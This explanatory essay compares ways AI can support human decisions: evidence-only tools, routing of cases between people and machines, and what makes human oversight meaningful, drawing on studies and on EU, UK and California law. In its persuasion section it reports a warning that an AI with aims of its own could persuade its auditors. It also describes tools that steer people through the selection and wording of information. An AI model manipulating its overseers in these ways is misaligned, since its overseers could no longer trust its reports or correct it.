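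In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the sum with a network of arguments. In their example, symptoms support or attack diagnoses, and diagnoses support or attack treatments. One piece of evidence can also weaken another, which a simple list of weights can't show. A formula passes the strengths up through the network, and the user can dispute any weight or link. With neutral starting weights, antiviral drugs and antibiotics each score 0.40, and a bronchodilator, which opens the airways, scores 0.31. These scores are not probabilities, so a doctor can't compare them with her decision threshold.

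Yin and colleagues describe the resulting ranking as the system's preferences and not a final decision. But a ranking with one treatment at the top is close to a verdict, and Miller warned in 2023 that showing probabilities for each option might make people fixate on the most likely one. The weights can also reveal the model's own prediction. Le and colleagues point out that if all the hypotheses start out equally likely, the prediction is the one with the highest total weight, so anyone can find it by adding up the bars for each diagnosis. Evaluative AI changes the order in which the doctor sees things, since the evidence comes first and the doctor has to do some work to get from it to the answer.

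### Comments on the person's own plan

Evaluative AI works best when there is a short list of hypotheses to choose from. Many decisions have no such list, but a tool can start from the person's own plan instead. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared two assistants they had built on the language model GPT-4o for people choosing investments. With ExtendAI, users wrote down what they intended to buy and sell and why, and the assistant returned their text with comments. The researchers instructed it to point out gaps, such as two funds that overlapped, without recommending particular funds. With RecommendAI, users pressed a button and got a list of funds to add or drop.

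The 21 participants, most of whom had invested before, built a portfolio for an imaginary, cautious 40-year-old who wanted to invest for about ten years. They chose from 31 funds in three rounds, each set two years after the last, and had another 10,000 dollars to invest each time. They had no assistant in the first round. They used a different assistant in each of the next two rounds, in random order, and could ask each for help only once. The researchers made up the later news and prices so that nobody could rely on memory.

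| | ExtendAI | RecommendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 17.5 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Workload score (NASA-TLX) | 57.0 | 52.5 |
| Average increase in countries held | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Felt confident before seeing the result | 67% | 86% |
| Felt satisfied after seeing the result | 67% | 43% |
| Got new insights | 52% | 67% |
| Found the assistant helpful | 81% | 71% |
| Preferred it overall | 10 people | 11 people |

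Reicherts and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that ExtendAI led to slightly better decisions. The number of countries varied so much between participants that a difference of 0.7 countries means little, and RecommendAI did slightly better at spreading money across industries. The researchers call the study exploratory and ran no significance tests.

With RecommendAI, 18 people felt confident beforehand but only nine were satisfied afterwards, while with ExtendAI, 14 felt confident and 14 were satisfied. Reicherts and colleagues suggest that people relied too much on the recommendations, or that they felt less responsible for the result and blamed the assistant when the result was bad. But satisfaction also depended on invented prices, so it doesn't reliably show whether a decision was sensible.

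In interviews, people who were still making up their minds found ExtendAI's comments useful, but those who had already worked out a full plan tended to dismiss them. One admitted, "I was kind of looking for sentences confirming my strategy." Writing the plan took more than eight minutes on average, which accounts for nearly all of the extra time, and may also have made people more attached to it. RecommendAI's suggestions arrived before people had formed a view, so they brought in more new ideas but left less room for independent thought.

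### Warnings nobody asked for

A doctor can ask for the evidence on a clot only if a clot has occurred to her or appears on the list. Similarly, ExtendAI helps only people who stop to write down a plan. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, has sketched tools for people who don't know that they need help. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) calls them "angels-on-the-shoulder" and includes three that bear on decisions:

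- **Guardian angels** run in the background of email, chat and documents and look for signs that someone is about to do something they will regret. The response depends on the risk. It could be a small visual cue, a question, an explicit warning or, if the user has agreed, a message to someone they trust. A simple version could catch an angry email and suggest waiting before sending it.
- **Deep briefing** gives a person facing a decision a summary like one from an expert chief of staff. It covers who has a stake in the outcome, what happened in similar cases, the best options and the main uncertainties, and the reader can expand any part or change an assumption and run the analysis again.
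- **Reflection scaffolding** works like a coach who mostly listens, asks questions and pushes back on claims that seem wrong.

The briefing tool does some of the choosing by selecting the top options, but the person still makes the decision. Forethought worries that if people handed over decisions entirely, and did so widely enough, humanity could gradually end up without power over its own affairs.

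Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) wants these tools soon because people are making consequential decisions about AI with little foresight. It compares this to landing on an unknown planet and opening the airlock without checking for air. Developers and governments may have to decide quickly on matters that affect the long-term future, and some of their mistakes will be avoidable, such as adopting a policy without understanding the incentives it creates. If AI can help people avoid those mistakes, it would be most valuable while the larger decisions about AI are still open.

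The argument is plausible, but Forethought labels the sketches a rough research note and reports no tests. It also concedes that people can be happy with decisions that are bad for the world. A guardian angel that interrupts too often would be annoying, so it would have to be very reliable before anyone kept it switched on. The people with the most to gain may be the least willing to use such tools. Forethought is particularly concerned about decision-makers in governments and AI companies, whose blind spots affect everyone else.

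### Objections and replies

**The choice of evidence can steer people as much as a verdict can.** If the tool had left the normal heart rate off its list, the doctor would have seen a 25% risk of a clot instead of 14% and started the blood thinner, believing the decision was entirely her own. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025), in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, point out that evaluative AI typically produces its evidence without the person's involvement, so part of the analysis is still automated. Forethought warns of "fallen angels", tools closely related to its own that would manipulate people or limit their choices.

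Supporters can reply that a recommendation also rests on selected evidence and usually shows less of it. With evaluative AI, the doctor can at least ask for the case against any option and change how much weight each finding gets. This lets her correct for a finding that counts for too much, but not for one the system didn't show her.

**People may prefer an answer.** In a survey at a talk, only three of more than 100 people chose Bluster over Prudence, but the names alone made the question leading. Reicherts and colleagues' participants, who had used both kinds of assistant, split almost evenly, and slightly more said they would use RecommendAI in real life. Miller expects evaluative AI to take more effort and concedes that many people would choose less work even if it led to worse decisions. He thinks designers may have to accept this.

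The extra effort is worthwhile only if it improves decisions, and experiments have produced mixed results. Le and colleagues found higher accuracy without a recommendation, while Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found no significant difference. Miller also admits that people who ignore recommendations might ignore evidence too. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about two-thirds of participants opened every available document when checking claims, which is somewhat reassuring. But the documents were on the same screen as the claim, and participants also saw the AI's prediction, so the result doesn't show how people behave when they get no verdict.

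**Withholding a strong answer can lead to deaths.** Suppose a doctor is about to send a patient home with a diagnosis of a strained muscle, but the model puts the risk of a clot at 30%. If the tool never shows its own estimate, the patient will go home. Miller's framework allows an exception in which the doctor first explores the options and reaches her own answer, and the tool intervenes only if its estimate differs from hers by more than a set amount. Zhang (2025), in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, reaches a similar position after studying how pilots decide whether to divert to another airport. He favours supporting the steps that lead up to the decision and giving a recommendation towards the end.

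The exception works only if the tool accounts for how harmful each kind of error is. If it warned doctors only when a clot was more likely than not, it would give no warning at 30%. With a missed clot 19 times as bad as an unneeded scan, sending home 100 patients like this one would do 570 units of harm, while scanning them all would do 70. The warning should therefore appear whenever the risk is above the doctor's 5% threshold and she isn't planning a scan. This requires a calibrated probability, and the warning is in effect a recommendation shown only to doctors who are about to act against it. Doctors would also learn that no warning means a risk below 5%, so they would get a kind of verdict even when no warning appeared.

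A late warning lets the doctor think the case through for herself first. But it may be easier to dismiss, as people who had settled on a plan found with ExtendAI's comments.

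## The case for letting the machine decide the cases it handles better

A doctor who gets a late warning can still overrule it, and sometimes she will overrule a correct one. Supporters of routing see this as a weakness of any system that leaves every final decision to a person. They argue that if the machine is right more often than the doctor on some kinds of case, her changes to its answers will remove more correct answers than they add. They therefore want the machine to decide those cases alone and the doctor to spend her time on the rest.

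### Formulas against expert judgement

The argument is older than AI. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of making predictions from facts about a person: clinical prediction, in which an expert thinks the facts over, and statistical prediction, in which a formula or a table of past results combines them. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) report that, after they corrected the score of one study, the formula did at least as well as the experts in all of them.

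Some of the formulas were crude. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about prisoners in Illinois, such as their age and type of offence, and counted how many were favourable. Recht (2025) recounts in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Grove and Meehl report that prison psychiatrists judging the same kind of case were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure, and that they left many cases undecided. In Recht's figures, however, the count did at least as well as both of the psychiatrists he lists.

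In a 1943 study, counsellors predicted the grades of new college students after interviewing them and reading their test results and an eight-page personal form. A formula that used only an aptitude score and high-school grades predicted women's grades as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

Later reviews reached the same conclusion with more studies. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found that statistical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula was substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and the experts in 6% to 16%. In an earlier count of the same 136 studies, Grove and Meehl found that 64 favoured the formula, 64 were roughly equal and 8 favoured the experts. The experts' experience made little difference, and in most studies they had more information than the formula did.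 In a 2006 review of 48 predictions, which Recht also describes, statistical methods did better in 52% and experts in 10%.

### Why the formula tends to do better

Recht argues that this result follows almost by definition from scoring predictions on average. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records and 30 of them will reoffend. A statistical rule predicts that none will, and is right about 70. A parole officer with the same records tries to pick out the 30, but she can only guess because the records are identical. If she names 30 prisoners, she can expect 9 of them to reoffend and 49 of the other 70 not to. That makes 58 correct predictions, 12 fewer than the rule.

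The same is true of probabilities. The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that didn't, so lower scores are better. If a fraction *q* of a group reoffends and the forecaster gives everyone in it the probability *p*, the average score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the best choice is *p* = *q*, the group's own rate. If 30% reoffend, a forecast of 30% scores 0.21 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

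The parole officer can beat the rule only if she has information it doesn't use. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will predict better than a rule based on his past attendance. Meehl accepted that experts notice such things, but he wanted to count how often their exceptions turned out to be right, and in that sense "the actuary will have the final word". Suppose a doctor overrules a yes-or-no tool 40 times because the patient seems different, and she is right 15 times. The tool was right the other 25 times, so she would have done better to follow it every time.

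The proof assumes that the rule uses the true rates, whereas a real formula estimates them from past cases. Recht points out that developers can choose uninformative data or have too little of it, and that missing records are a constant problem. A bad formula can therefore do worse than a good expert. Evidence from the courts is mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a 2018 simulation in which an algorithm improved on judges' pretrial release decisions and reduced racial disparities. But such simulations have to assume what detained defendants would have done if released, because nobody can observe it. The review also describes a comparison in which a risk tool's recommendations misclassified more defendants than the judges did and were unnecessarily harsh in imposing cash bail.

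Meehl limited his claim to questions with a few possible answers and data that a machine can read. He thought expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions. Experts can also supply the data, even when a scale combines it better than they do. In a 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia, a scale combined 30 ratings, some of them psychiatrists' own impressions of the patient. It correctly predicted 90% of the remissions, while the psychiatric staff predicted 52%.

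### When people see the machine's answer

Many experts reply that they use both a formula and their own judgment. Grove and Meehl reject this compromise because the two can disagree. If a formula predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the admissions committee predicts that he will do badly, the school cannot both admit and reject him. The committee might, however, learn when to trust the formula and when to trust itself. Testing that requires comparing the results of people alone, the machine alone, and the two together.

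*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments that reported all three. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise in October 2026 for generative AI, which includes language models.

To combine experiments with different scales, both reviews use a measure called Hedges' *g*:

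*g* = *J* × (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary. *J* is a number just below 1 that corrects an upward bias in small samples; for two groups of 20 people it is about 0.98. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.64 is a lead of 6.4 points. On a test where scores differ by only a few points, the same *g* would be a much smaller lead in points.

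| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Results behind the comparison with people alone | 370 | 1,955, from 420 papers |
| Results behind the comparison with the better of the two | 370 | 171, from 54 experiments |

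The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. In both reviews, people did better with AI than alone, but the combination fell short of complementarity. On scores alone, it would have been better to use whichever was stronger by itself. This comparison can be slightly unfair to the combination when people and AI score about the same, because the higher of two noisy averages is more likely to have been raised by chance.

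The results behind these averages differ widely between experiments. The statistic *I*² measures the share of this variation that does not come from chance in choosing participants. For the comparison with the better of the two, it was 97.7% in 2024 and 93.8% in 2026. A hospital therefore can't assume that its own doctors will lose 0.35 of a standard deviation if it gives them a language model.

In the 2024 review, much depended on who was stronger to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, with a *g* of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments, which used the same design and an AI with the same accuracy:

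| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are bad at it overrule correct answers. This hypothesis would explain why giving people the final say helped with the birds and did harm with the hotel reviews. The 2024 review also found no significant benefit from showing the AI's confidence or an explanation, which is evidence against the hope that people can use a stated confidence to judge when to rely on a recommendation. The 2026 review, however, linked explanations to larger gains over people alone.

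These results are stronger evidence against always giving a person the final say than for routing, which few of the experiments tried. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average *g* was 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a loss or a large gain. In 2026 Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work, both against people alone (*p* = 0.005) and against the better of the two (*p* = 0.031). A *p* value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference. The researchers tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests. In 20 tests with no real differences, an average of one would give a *p* value below 0.05 by chance. Experiments that divided the work may also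 have differed in other ways, and the researchers describe the finding as exploratory.

Another weakness of the 2026 review is that AI agents did nearly all the work. They searched for papers, decided which to include, and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and had a model from a different developer check another 30. The second model's decisions matched the agents' for 90% of the abstracts and 83% of the full papers it checked, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. But finding no errors in 30 papers is still compatible with errors in up to about 10% of papers, and two models can make the same mistake. It helps that the earlier review, which people did by hand with almost entirely different studies, found the same pattern. Selection may matter more than extraction errors, since only 54 of the 451 experiments also tested the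 AI alone, and those 54 may not be typical. Without the eight experiments that the researchers flagged as outliers, the shortfall against the better of the two shrinks from 0.35 to 0.20.

### Routing 1,000 cases

Routing gives each case to whichever is more likely to get it right. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans to read. The machine is confident about 850 of them and unsure about 150. Records of past scans, which both the machine and the doctors read, show how accurate each is on the two groups. (The figures are illustrative.)

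| | 850 confident cases | 150 other cases | Right out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 92%, or 782 right | 60%, or 90 right | 872 (87.2%) |
| People alone | 80%, or 680 right | 70%, or 105 right | 785 (78.5%) |
| Routing | Machine: 782 right | People: 105 right | 887 (88.7%) |

Routing is 1.5 percentage points more accurate than the machine alone. This is the share of cases sent to people multiplied by their advantage on those cases, or 15% × (70% − 60%). The gain is small, but the doctors read 150 scans instead of 1,000. If the extra time let them get 80% of the difficult scans right instead of 70%, the total number correct would rise to 902. Researchers at Google DeepMind have reported that this kind of routing improved accuracy in fact-checking.

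Now suppose the hospital keeps the same arrangement but also lets the doctors overrule the machine on the 850 confident cases. They change 100 of its yes-or-no answers, correcting 30 errors and introducing 70. The number of correct answers falls from 887 to 847, which is worse than using the machine alone, even though the doctors caught nearly half of its 68 errors in this group.

The cut-off for routing depends on how accurate the doctors are. The machine should keep any case it is more likely than they are to get right, even if its chance of being right is only 75%. A case with a confidence of 90% should go to a doctor if doctors get 95% of such cases right. The hospital therefore has to measure the doctors and the machine on the same cases, which requires a period in which both decide and someone later establishes the correct answer.

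### What routing needs

For routing to help, the machine's confidence has to separate the cases it gets right from the ones it gets wrong. If its confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the 150 cases sent to people would be a random sample. The machine would get 87.2% of the remaining 850 right and people 78.5% of the 150, for a total of about 859, compared with 872 if the machine decided every case.

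Current language models are often highly confident in wrong answers. A router with a 90% confidence cut-off would have let through 22 of the 26 wrong answers that GPT-5.6 Sol gave in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*.

Routing also helps only if people do better than the machine on the cases they receive. If scans are difficult because the images are blurred, doctors may struggle with them too. If the doctors get only 55% of the 150 right, routing yields about 865 correct answers, fewer than the 872 from the machine alone, and the best policy is to let the machine decide every case.

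How much better routing could get depends on how often the doctors and the machine get the same scans wrong. If the doctors fail on every scan that the machine gets wrong, no router can improve on the machine. If errors are independent within each group, at least one of the two is right on 1 − 0.08 × 0.20 = 98.4% of the confident cases and 1 − 0.40 × 0.30 = 88% of the others, or about 968 in total. That is an upper limit, because a router would have to know who was right in each case to reach it. But it is far enough above 887 that a hospital could avoid many errors by finding better signs of who will be right than the machine's confidence alone.

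The harm errors do matters as well as their number. Suppose the 850 cases are decisions about whom to scan, with the earlier weights of 1 for an unneeded scan and 19 for a missed clot. If 12 of the machine's 68 errors are missed clots and the rest are unneeded scans, they do 228 + 56 = 284 units of harm. People make 170 errors on these cases, but if only 4 are missed clots, the harm is 76 + 166 = 242. People should then decide these cases, although they are wrong more than twice as often as the machine. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise say that rare but very harmful errors can justify keeping people involved even when AI is more accurate on average.

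### How far the argument reaches now

Routing matters because machines are better than experts at more than forecasting parole outcomes and college grades. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI has passed expert performance on a growing range of well-defined tasks with checkable answers. In late 2023, for example, experts with PhDs scored 65% on a set of graduate-level science questions in their own fields, and the best model scored 39%. Within about a year, models were scoring higher than the experts.

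The evidence is weaker for the work professionals actually do. One paper reports that an AI system correctly diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of 304 difficult published cases, while 21 doctors averaged 20%. Margondai and colleagues point out that the cases were unusually hard, the doctors were generalists who could not search or consult colleagues, and the researchers were affiliated with a company that had an interest in the system. A hospital could not use those figures to decide which cases to route to the system, because it needs to know how its own doctors perform on its own patients with their usual resources. In OpenAI's test of professional tasks from 44 occupations, graders rated the best 2025 model's work as at least equal to the human expert's in just under half the comparisons.

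Margondai and colleagues think people keep an advantage in long projects, in unfamiliar problems and in knowing when they are wrong. Much of their evidence comes from models released between 2023 and 2025, and newer systems have already made some of it out of date. Knowing when an answer is wrong is the most important of these advantages for routing. If a model outscores experts but gives no indication of which of its answers are wrong, the router has no basis for dividing the cases, so either the machine or people must decide all of them.

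### Accuracy at what, and for whom

Scans have a correct answer that later tests can reveal, but many decisions don't. A parole board can find out whether a prisoner reoffended, but not whether it was right to release him, which also depends on how its members weigh public safety against a fair sentence. Recht objects that once someone has chosen the score, the best procedure follows mechanically from it. If the board scores decisions only by reoffending, a formula will do well but leave out everything else the board cares about. In such a setting, a machine that is "92% right" agrees 92% of the time with the answers someone chose to count as correct.

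Grove and Meehl's partial answer is that people choose an action because they expect it to change what happens, so they are making a prediction whether they admit it or not. The formula can supply that prediction, even if it can't decide which outcomes matter. This is a good reason to give the board a probability, but it doesn't justify letting the machine decide.

A similar difficulty arises when the correct answer is clear but the person affected has her own view of the stakes. Grove and Meehl rightly reject the claim that averages are irrelevant to a unique individual. A patient considering a risky operation wants to know how many people die from it, and she would be angry if her surgeon replied that she was not a statistic. But once she has the figure, the choice depends on how much she minds each outcome. The woman with an 8% risk of a clot could reasonably decline a scan if she minded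 it twice as much as her doctor assumed. A router that ordered the scan would be applying the hospital's weights instead of hers. The hospital could ask every patient for her weights first, but that would use up some of the time that routing saves.

A formula fitted to old cases also becomes less accurate as conditions change. Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their systems for this reason, but medical risk scores can stay the same for decades, even though they stop working well within years. Suppose a new scanner reduces the machine's accuracy on the 850 confident cases from 92% to 78%, but its confidence stays high. Routing now gets 663 + 105 = 768 cases right, fewer than the 785 that people would get right alone. The drop in accuracy may go unnoticed because no doctor looks at those 850 cases.

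Grove and Meehl reply that experts' judgement can go out of date too, and that a clerk can keep track of how often a formula is right. For routing, this means regularly giving doctors a random sample of the machine's confident cases and establishing the correct answers. Reviewing the sample takes time, and the check depends on the doctors' skill, which may decline if they rarely see ordinary cases. When the correct answer takes years to emerge, as with some cancers, a warning that the machine has become less accurate may come too late for many patients.

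Finally, someone has to answer for the machine's errors, of which there are 68 in the example. If one of those patients dies, her family will want to know who decided. No doctor saw the scan, and the developer didn't choose the cut-off. Supporters of routing can say that the hospital decided when it adopted the rule, and should answer for it as it does for its equipment. They can add that requiring a doctor to approve all 850 results wouldn't give the family a better answer if the doctor had ten seconds for each and no realistic chance of finding the error.

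## The case that a final say counts only under certain conditions

A doctor who approves 850 scan results at ten seconds each finishes in under two and a half hours. Reading them properly, at five minutes each, would take about 71 hours. She signs every result, but supporters of the fourth view say she decides nothing, whatever the screen shows. They ask what she would need for her final say to be worth having, and what the hospital should do if it can't provide that.

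### Problems with requiring human oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills, court rulings and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that none of the three approaches gives reliable protection.

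An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having an employee click "approve". Such a ban also doesn't cover many of the systems that anger the public, because a judge or social worker already makes the final decision. Some laws let people ask for a human review afterwards, but by then the decision may have harmed them, and many won't know they can ask.

Discretion helps only if officials overrule a tool in the right cases. Green cites evidence that judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. He mentions an exception, a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose users caught many of its errors.

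The seven documents that call for "meaningful" involvement don't define it precisely, but they suggest that the person should be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information. Green replies that most officials in high-stakes settings can already disagree, that explanations have not made people better at spotting errors, and that people tend to focus on whatever the algorithm highlights.

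Green's second criticism is that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because the score can't improve sentencing if it may only accompany sentences that judges would have given anyway.

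Oversight can also shift blame onto people who have less control over a system. After a false facial-recognition match led the Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. The companies and the chief had more control over the system's use than the investigators did, and the chief had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm before adopting it. The agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, and show by experiment that people can oversee the algorithm and that it improves their decisions. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan.

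Green's evidence predates current language models, and some of it comes from experiments with members of the public. Most of it concerns average performance, which doesn't rule out good oversight in particular settings. For example, Vaccaro and colleagues describe a bird-identification task in which people who could overrule the AI did better than people or the AI alone. Green accepts that better training and design might help, and says how much is an open question. His second criticism applies however much oversight improves, because even a perfect overseer could make an unjust system look respectable.

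### Steering by order and wording

A system can influence a decision even when the person is entirely free to make it. Green cites experiments in which risk scores led judges, law students and members of the public to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. This effect didn't depend on their accepting a recommendation.

Systems that show no score can steer people too. Leaving a finding off a list can change what a doctor does, a point already conceded in the case for evidence-only support, and so can the order of the list. Suppose a patient's record contains 40 notes and the doctor has time to read ten. If the software rates pneumonia as the most likely diagnosis and lists the notes most relevant to it first, a note about a swollen calf might come 31st. The note is still available, but the doctor won't reach it, so the software's estimate will have shaped her decision without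 being shown to her.

Summaries can do the same through wording. Suppose, using illustrative figures, that a patient has a 4% chance of a clot before the doctor reads about her leg. The original note records that her calf has been sore and swollen since a long flight, which is three times as common in patients with a clot as in those without. That raises the odds from 4:96 to 12:96, or about 11%. The summary gives only "leg pain", which is 1.2 times as common, so the odds become 4.8:96, or just under 5%. A doctor who scans patients when the chance of a clot is at least 5% would scan her after reading the note but not after reading the summary, even though the summary is true.

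Without the software, the way information is presented would still influence a doctor's decision. Paper records put it in a particular order, and a colleague who hands over a patient chooses what to mention. But the doctor can ask her colleague what else he noticed. To have a comparable check on software, she needs to know how it selected the information, be able to open the original notes, and have time to do so.

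### Persuasion by volume of information

A chatbot can go further and argue for a conclusion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI systems and skilled people do this. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among participants who had chatted about something unrelated to politics. They first published the results in June 2026 and added a follow-up in September.

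The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more. Debaters who came back for about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them did not improve significantly.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they provide. They wrote an average of 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters, and replied almost at once. When the researchers limited them to roughly human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The limits changed length and speed together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

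This is weaker evidence about decision support than the headline suggests. The researchers told the AI systems to persuade people of a fixed position, an instruction a hospital would not normally give. The participants were paid online volunteers, whereas a doctor has training and responsibility for the patient. Knowing about the issue may offer some protection, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about it and 5.4 among those who knew more. The proposals also had no correct answer, so a change of opinion wasn't necessarily a mistake.

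The study does show that a system can change people's views substantially by giving them information, which is also what evidence-only support does. Participants were poor at noticing false claims. Whether they felt their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Among participants who answered the follow-up survey 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline is reassuring for politics, but less so for a doctor reading a scan, who acts within hours.

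Checking facts would not solve the problem either. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 95.7% of a chatbot's claims passed an accuracy threshold, and the chatbot still changed people's minds. Telling people that it intended to persuade them reduced the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that an AI system with aims of its own could use persuasion on its auditors. Their experiments didn't test this, but an auditor who relies on the system's own account of its work would find it hard to resist.

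### When the law treats a decision as automated

Laws on automated decisions have to set how much human involvement is enough. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when the person gives explicit consent. The article doesn't define "solely", but European regulators have advised that a token human gesture isn't enough, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

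The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) extended the rule in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A person who could not get a loan asked it for information about the score, and SCHUFA argued that the banks made the decisions. Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, explains that Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it affects the person significantly. The main dispute was whether a score could be a decision.

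The court ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party, such as a bank, "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's reasoning that treating the score as mere preparation would leave a gap in people's protection. SCHUFA could say it hadn't made the decision, and the bank often couldn't explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

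In the scan example, suppose a company supplies the "low risk" label and doctors send home nearly every patient who gets it. By analogy with SCHUFA, the company's label could count as the decision. But the doctors might have sent most of those patients home anyway, so a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that they relied on the label. The court didn't need to distinguish these explanations, and it didn't say how much reliance counts as "strongly". A hospital would have a better case that its doctors decide if they saw "8%" and chose differently for different patients.

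The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, including health. The government can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. The Act relaxed the general restrictions on automated decisions but kept stricter ones for sensitive data such as medical records. A doctor who examines the patient and considers the alternatives would probably pass the test, but one who sends her home based only on the label might not, because profiling produced the label.

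California's rules on automated decision-making technology are more specific. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, and businesses already using it have until 1 January 2027 to comply. To count as involved, a person must:

- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
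- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A doctor with ten seconds per patient does not meet the second requirement, even if she has the authority to overrule the tool. California's privacy law exempts much medical information, so the rules would often not apply to her hospital, but they give a clear test of what she would need for her final say to count.

### The EU AI Act

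The GDPR rule applies to a particular decision, whereas the EU's AI Act regulates the system before anyone uses it. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

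The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Article 6(3) of the European Union's AI Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they don't materially influence the decision. *Draft guidelines AI systems*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists four ways to qualify: the system may perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of completed human work, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, or do a preparatory task. The Act's preamble gives sorting incoming documents into categories as an example of a narrow procedural task.

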